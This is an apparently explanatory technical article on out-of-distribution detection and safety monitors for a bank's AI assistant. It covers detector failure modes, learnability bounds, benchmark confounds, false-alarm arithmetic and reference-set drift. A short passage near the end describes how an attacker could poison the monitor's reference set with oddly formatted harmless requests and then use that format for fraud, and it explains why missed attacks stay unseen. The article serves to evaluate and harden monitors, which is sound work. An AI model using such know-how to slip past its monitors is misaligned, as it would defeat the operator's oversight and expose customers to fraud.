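Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that operators should not expect a detector to recognize unfamiliar inputs if it is built on a model that has seen only familiar classes. Such a model learns features that separate those classes from one another, but these features may not separate them from anything else. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it labelled with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Fur is enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the classifier did not have to learn to tell a cat from a dog. Its vectors for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

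To see how far this applies to larger models, Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and three sets of unfamiliar images. For each pairing, they trained a linear classifier on the vectors of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that no real detector has. Even this linear classifier could not cleanly separate the harder sets. With a much larger model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the error was still more than 5 percentage points of AUROC. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate vectors that a linear one can't.

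A detector can also fail when the vectors capture the difference between familiar and unfamiliar messages, because most of their directions are unrelated to it. Suppose a vector has 768 independent directions, and unfamiliar messages differ from familiar ones by two standard deviations in each of ten directions. The average squared Mahalanobis distance is 768 for familiar messages and 808 for unfamiliar ones. Random variation in the other 758 directions mostly hides that difference, so the AUROC is only about 0.76. Using only the ten relevant directions would raise it above 0.99.

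Li and colleagues used each set of unfamiliar images to choose the directions that worked best for detecting it. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the choice did not transfer to other sets. For one model, the 32 directions that worked best for one set made detection worse on the other two. An operator who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive therefore can't choose the best directions in advance.

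*Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the same detector had error rates of 58.2% and 31.3% on the same unfamiliar images when used with two similar image models. It links such differences to the lengths of the vectors the models produce. Janiak and colleagues show that an operator can tune a correction for length using familiar data alone. This makes detectors more reliable, but it can't help them tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if the vectors don't reflect the difference.

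An operator can't judge a detector by how well it describes the familiar data, because a better description does not always improve detection. Li and colleagues started with the covariance matrix estimated from ImageNet vectors and gradually replaced it with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the fit to familiar images got worse, but detection of unfamiliar ones steadily improved.

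Adding a class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but struggled with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. If the bank added a 78th label for "anything else" and trained it on travel questions, the classifier would probably catch hotel bookings but could easily miss mortgages.

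### What carries over to text

In their one test on a language model, Li and colleagues used BART to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The detectors scored unfamiliarity by the model's confidence, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs. They also accepted about 95% of pairs based on image captions, and between 83% and 88% of pairs made from questions and Wikipedia text. Accepting the caption pairs is a less serious failure than it looks, because those pairs have the same three possible labels and BART may classify many of them correctly. Both results provide little evidence about model-agnostic rejectors, which don't use the model's confidence.

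Missing features should be less of a problem for language models. The image models' detection improved sharply when their pre-training data included pictures like the unfamiliar ones. A language model's pre-training data almost certainly covers medicines and mortgages, which may be why distance scores detect far shift so well. Fine-tuning can still remove a distinction, as when RoBERTa placed questions about bills among questions about balances.

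Irrelevant directions clearly matter in text too. Subtracting a background distance greatly improved detection on Larson and colleagues' customer requests without changing the vectors, so the vectors already contained information that the original distance missed. Li and colleagues found that the same correction made little difference or did harm on vision transformers.

They did not repeat their analysis of directions on text, so it is unclear how much of a text detector's error comes from missing features and how much from irrelevant ones. It is also unclear whether directions that help detect medical questions would help detect mortgage questions. The bank could find out for its own model with a few hundred questions of each kind.

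### When detection is possible in principle

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether an algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's error rate gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable rate as the number of familiar examples grows. This standard is demanding because the same algorithm must succeed for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

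If the two sources can produce the same inputs, detection is generally not learnable. Suppose "I can't log in" makes up 1% of the bank's messages and 10% of messages meant for another company. If 5% of 100,000 messages are misdirected, 950 copies of this message are meant for the bank and 500 are not, so the bank should accept it. If 20% are misdirected, 800 are meant for the bank and 2,000 are not, so the bank should reject it. An algorithm trained only on the bank's own messages cannot learn the 10% or the share of misdirected messages, so it cannot determine which choice is right.

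Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar messages don't overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and messages from an unfamiliar source could fall in any of them. New messages from familiar sources also fall in these gaps, so a detector that rejects everything there will reject many legitimate requests, but accepting everything may mean missing the unfamiliar source entirely.

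Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources that don't overlap. When 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate from accepting every input. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a sufficiently simple family of detectors contains a perfect one.

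Further assumptions make detection possible. The simplest is a known minimum gap between the two sources. If no unfamiliar message lies within 1 unit of a familiar one, the bank can accept every message within 1 unit of a reference example without accepting any unfamiliar ones. With more reference examples, it rejects fewer familiar messages. Garov and Chaudhuri's results for sources that don't overlap are as follows.

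| Further assumption | Can an algorithm learn to detect? | Can the operator know in advance how many examples are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap | Yes | Only with a known limit on the size of the familiar region |
| A known limit on how abruptly the density of either source changes | Yes | Only with a known limit on the size of the familiar region |
| A familiar region without dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
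| The same, with familiar inputs spread out instead of concentrated on an edge or at single points | Yes | No |

The limit on abrupt changes works much like a gap, because it prevents unfamiliar inputs from crowding right up against familiar ones.

For the bank, the gap must be between vectors, but messages with opposite meanings can have nearly the same vector. Fang and colleagues say that far shifts fit the assumption of a gap, while some near shifts may involve overlap and so may not be learnable. Consistent with this, detection in the LLaMA tests was nearly perfect on far shift and uneven on near shift.

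Fang and colleagues also show that some neural networks can learn to detect any source that doesn't overlap with the familiar one if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets that condition, but the number of possible inputs is too large for this to help in practice. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ possible messages of 50 tokens.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the impossibility results to AUROC and conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works universally. Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic about practice, and suggest that detectors may succeed on benchmarks because real data has convenient properties, such as a gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples. That seems plausible, but a gap between bank messages and film reviews doesn't imply one between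 bank messages and fraud attempts.

### Tests that compare two datasets

Most benchmarks treat one dataset as familiar and another as unfamiliar, but the two usually differ in many ways besides the one the researcher wants to study. Suppose the bank tests a detector on customer messages of 5 to 30 words and news articles of at least 200. A detector that only counted words would get an AUROC of 1, yet it would accept nearly every short question about medicines. Differences in capital letters, line breaks, multiple-choice options or a particular website's conventions can inflate scores in the same way.

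A distance measure responds to any of these differences that affect the vectors, so a good benchmark score may have little to do with the requests an operator cares about.

In the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, training and test conversations overlap in length and reading level, so those features can't separate them perfectly, but a detector that used only those features could still score well. If a feature's values form two bell curves whose means are 1.5 standard deviations apart, the curves share about 45% of their area, yet a detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC of about 0.86. Researchers should therefore report the AUROC of length alone, and of a simple classifier given only format, alongside the detector's score.

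Other controls change the test data. Liu and colleagues withheld some request types from a single dataset, which kept the source and format roughly constant. To test whether a detector responds to harm, researchers can collect harmless and harmful requests from the same website, with similar lengths and subjects, and check that it flags only the harmful ones. They can also change the style and keep the meaning, as Feng and colleagues did by translating safe conversations into Swahili. A detector that flags the translations is responding to something other than harm.

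Benchmarks can also overstate a detector's performance because of how its threshold is set. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that researchers often set the threshold separately for each pair of datasets, but an operator has to choose one threshold before knowing what inputs will arrive.

Two image detectors, ODIN and SNGP, were each tested with a single threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images. ODIN missed 4.3% of the images in one unfamiliar set but 50.9% of pictures of house numbers, although its AUROC on house numbers was 0.90. SNGP missed only 5.0% of the house numbers but 14.1% of the first set. The detectors had trouble with different datasets, so an operator can't test on one difficult dataset and assume that a detector will do better on the rest.

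When the researchers set ODIN's threshold using a fourth dataset, which looked more like the training images, the threshold was lower. The share of house numbers that ODIN missed fell to 17.0%, but its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 19.6%.

### When harmful requests are rare

When harmful requests are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the bank uses Feng and colleagues' monitor, a guard model with two detectors. On their MOOD benchmark, the monitor caught 45.7% of unsafe conversations on average while flagging 1% of familiar safe ones. At those rates, it would catch about 46 harmful requests and flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, would be 4.4%.

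The general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the false alarm rate. For half of the flagged requests to be harmful, the bank would need a false alarm rate of about 0.046%, more than 20 times lower, without catching fewer harmful ones.

Real traffic also includes harmless requests unlike the reference set. Suppose these make up 2% of the harmless traffic, or 1,998 requests, and the monitor flags 97.8% of them, as it did with the Swahili conversations. That adds 1,954 false alarms to the 979 from familiar requests, for a total of about 2,933, and precision falls to 1.5%. Swahili may be an extreme case, and the monitor would presumably flag requests closer to the reference set less often, but the bank can't know how much less without testing the monitor on them.

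The guard model alone caught 38.8% of unsafe conversations and flagged none of the Swahili ones. On the same traffic, it would catch about 39 harmful requests and raise 979 false alarms. Adding the detectors would therefore catch about 7 more harmful requests and flag 1,954 more harmless ones, or roughly 280 more false alarms for each additional harmful request caught.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged requests. If a clerk spends two minutes on each, the full monitor takes about 99 hours of work per 100,000 requests, compared with 34 for the guard model alone. A bank might accept that workload to stop seven serious frauds, but not to stop seven rude jokes. If the assistant refuses flagged requests instead, no clerk is needed, but 2,933 customers with harmless requests get no answer.

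The bank finds out about false alarms, but mostly not about the harmful requests that the monitor misses. In this example, the monitor accepts about 97,000 requests, 54 of them harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 accepted requests would contain, on average, about half of one harmful request. The bank would have to read around 18,000 to find ten. It can measure the false alarm rate within days of launching the system, but it may never get a good estimate of how many harmful requests the system misses.

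### Updating the reference set

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to review flagged requests and add the harmless ones to the reference set. Suppose the bank's only detector is the Mahalanobis distance, and adding 20 examples helps as much as adding 20 Swahili conversations did in Feng and colleagues' test. False alarms would fall from about 2,945 to 1,131, and precision would rise from 1.5% to 3.8%.

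The work takes little effort if the novel requests are all of one kind. If they are of 50 kinds, each accounts for about 40 requests in 100,000, and collecting 20 examples of every kind means finding and checking 1,000 requests. If a kind appears only once in 100,000 requests, the bank would need 2 million requests to collect 20 examples. Customers also keep making new kinds of requests. The bank will probably fix its most common false alarms quickly but still have many rare ones, which may mostly affect small groups of customers.

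Adding a flagged request to the reference examples also widens what the detector accepts. Suppose a nearest-neighbour detector accepts anything within 1 unit of a reference example. The outermost example is at 5, and a certain kind of harmful request lies at 10. The detector flags a harmless request at 6.5, and a clerk reviews it and adds it to the reference examples. The same happens later with harmless requests at 8 and 9.5. The detector now accepts the harmful kind, which is only 0.5 units from a reference example, even though the clerks judged every request correctly.

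Clerks will also make mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of the harmful requests that the monitor catches, about five enter the reference set for every 100,000 requests, and each makes similar requests look familiar. An attacker could exploit the process by sending harmless requests in an unusual format until the bank adds them to the set, then using that format for fraud.

The bank can limit this drift by running a fixed set of harmful requests through the monitor before and after every update. The set should include requests in the same language or format as the new examples. If the bank adds Swahili conversations, for instance, it should translate some known attacks into Swahili and check whether the monitor still catches them. With a Mahalanobis detector, it could also give the new group its own mean instead of stretching the existing covariance matrix to cover it.

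After each update, the bank also has to reset the threshold using held-out messages that include the new kind of message, because the conformal guarantee holds only for traffic like the calibration set.

### What to test before deployment

An operator can first run the detector on recent traffic without letting it block anything. This shows how many requests it would flag and, after some review, how many of those are harmless. The operator should set the threshold beforehand, using familiar data or a validation set kept separate from the final test, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend.

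The overall false alarm rate can be low even when the detector rejects almost all messages from one group, so the operator should also measure the rate for each language, customer group and new product. With about 200 messages per group, the operator can estimate a rate of 5% to within roughly 3 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to detect a problem like the one with Swahili.

The operator needs a separate test to measure missed requests, because real traffic contains too few known examples. The operator should assemble several kinds of unfamiliar or harmful request, including near shifts, and withhold at least some of them from whoever builds the detector. The test should use the same threshold for every kind, and the operator should report the lowest catch rate as well as the average. Sample size also matters, because a detector that catches all 100 examples of an attack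 could still miss about 3% of such attacks.

The last test is whether a simpler method would do as well at the same coverage. If the detector is meant to prevent wrong answers, the operator should withhold the same number of answers using the model's own confidence and compare the errors that remain. If it is meant to keep an assistant on topic, the simpler method could be a written instruction to refuse off-topic requests. If it is meant to be a safety monitor, the simpler method is the guard model with a lower threshold.

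Feng and colleagues' guard model alone caught 33.7%, 38.8% and 44.1% of unsafe conversations at false alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, so each doubling of the rate added about 5 percentage points. If that pattern continued, the guard model would catch about 47% at a rate of 3%. In the bank's traffic with 2% novel requests, that rate would produce about 2,940 false alarms, provided the guard model still flagged almost no novel requests. The full monitor catches 46% with about as many false alarms, so the detectors would add nothing.

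The detector is worth adding, however, if the bank has no novel traffic or keeps its reference set up to date. Without novel requests, the full monitor catches 46 harmful requests with 999 false alarms, while the guard model alone catches 39 with the same number of false alarms. After the bank adds 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set, the guard model with the Mahalanobis distance catches about 45 with 1,131 false alarms, and the guard model alone would catch about 40. The bank can find out which case it is in only by measuring its own traffic.
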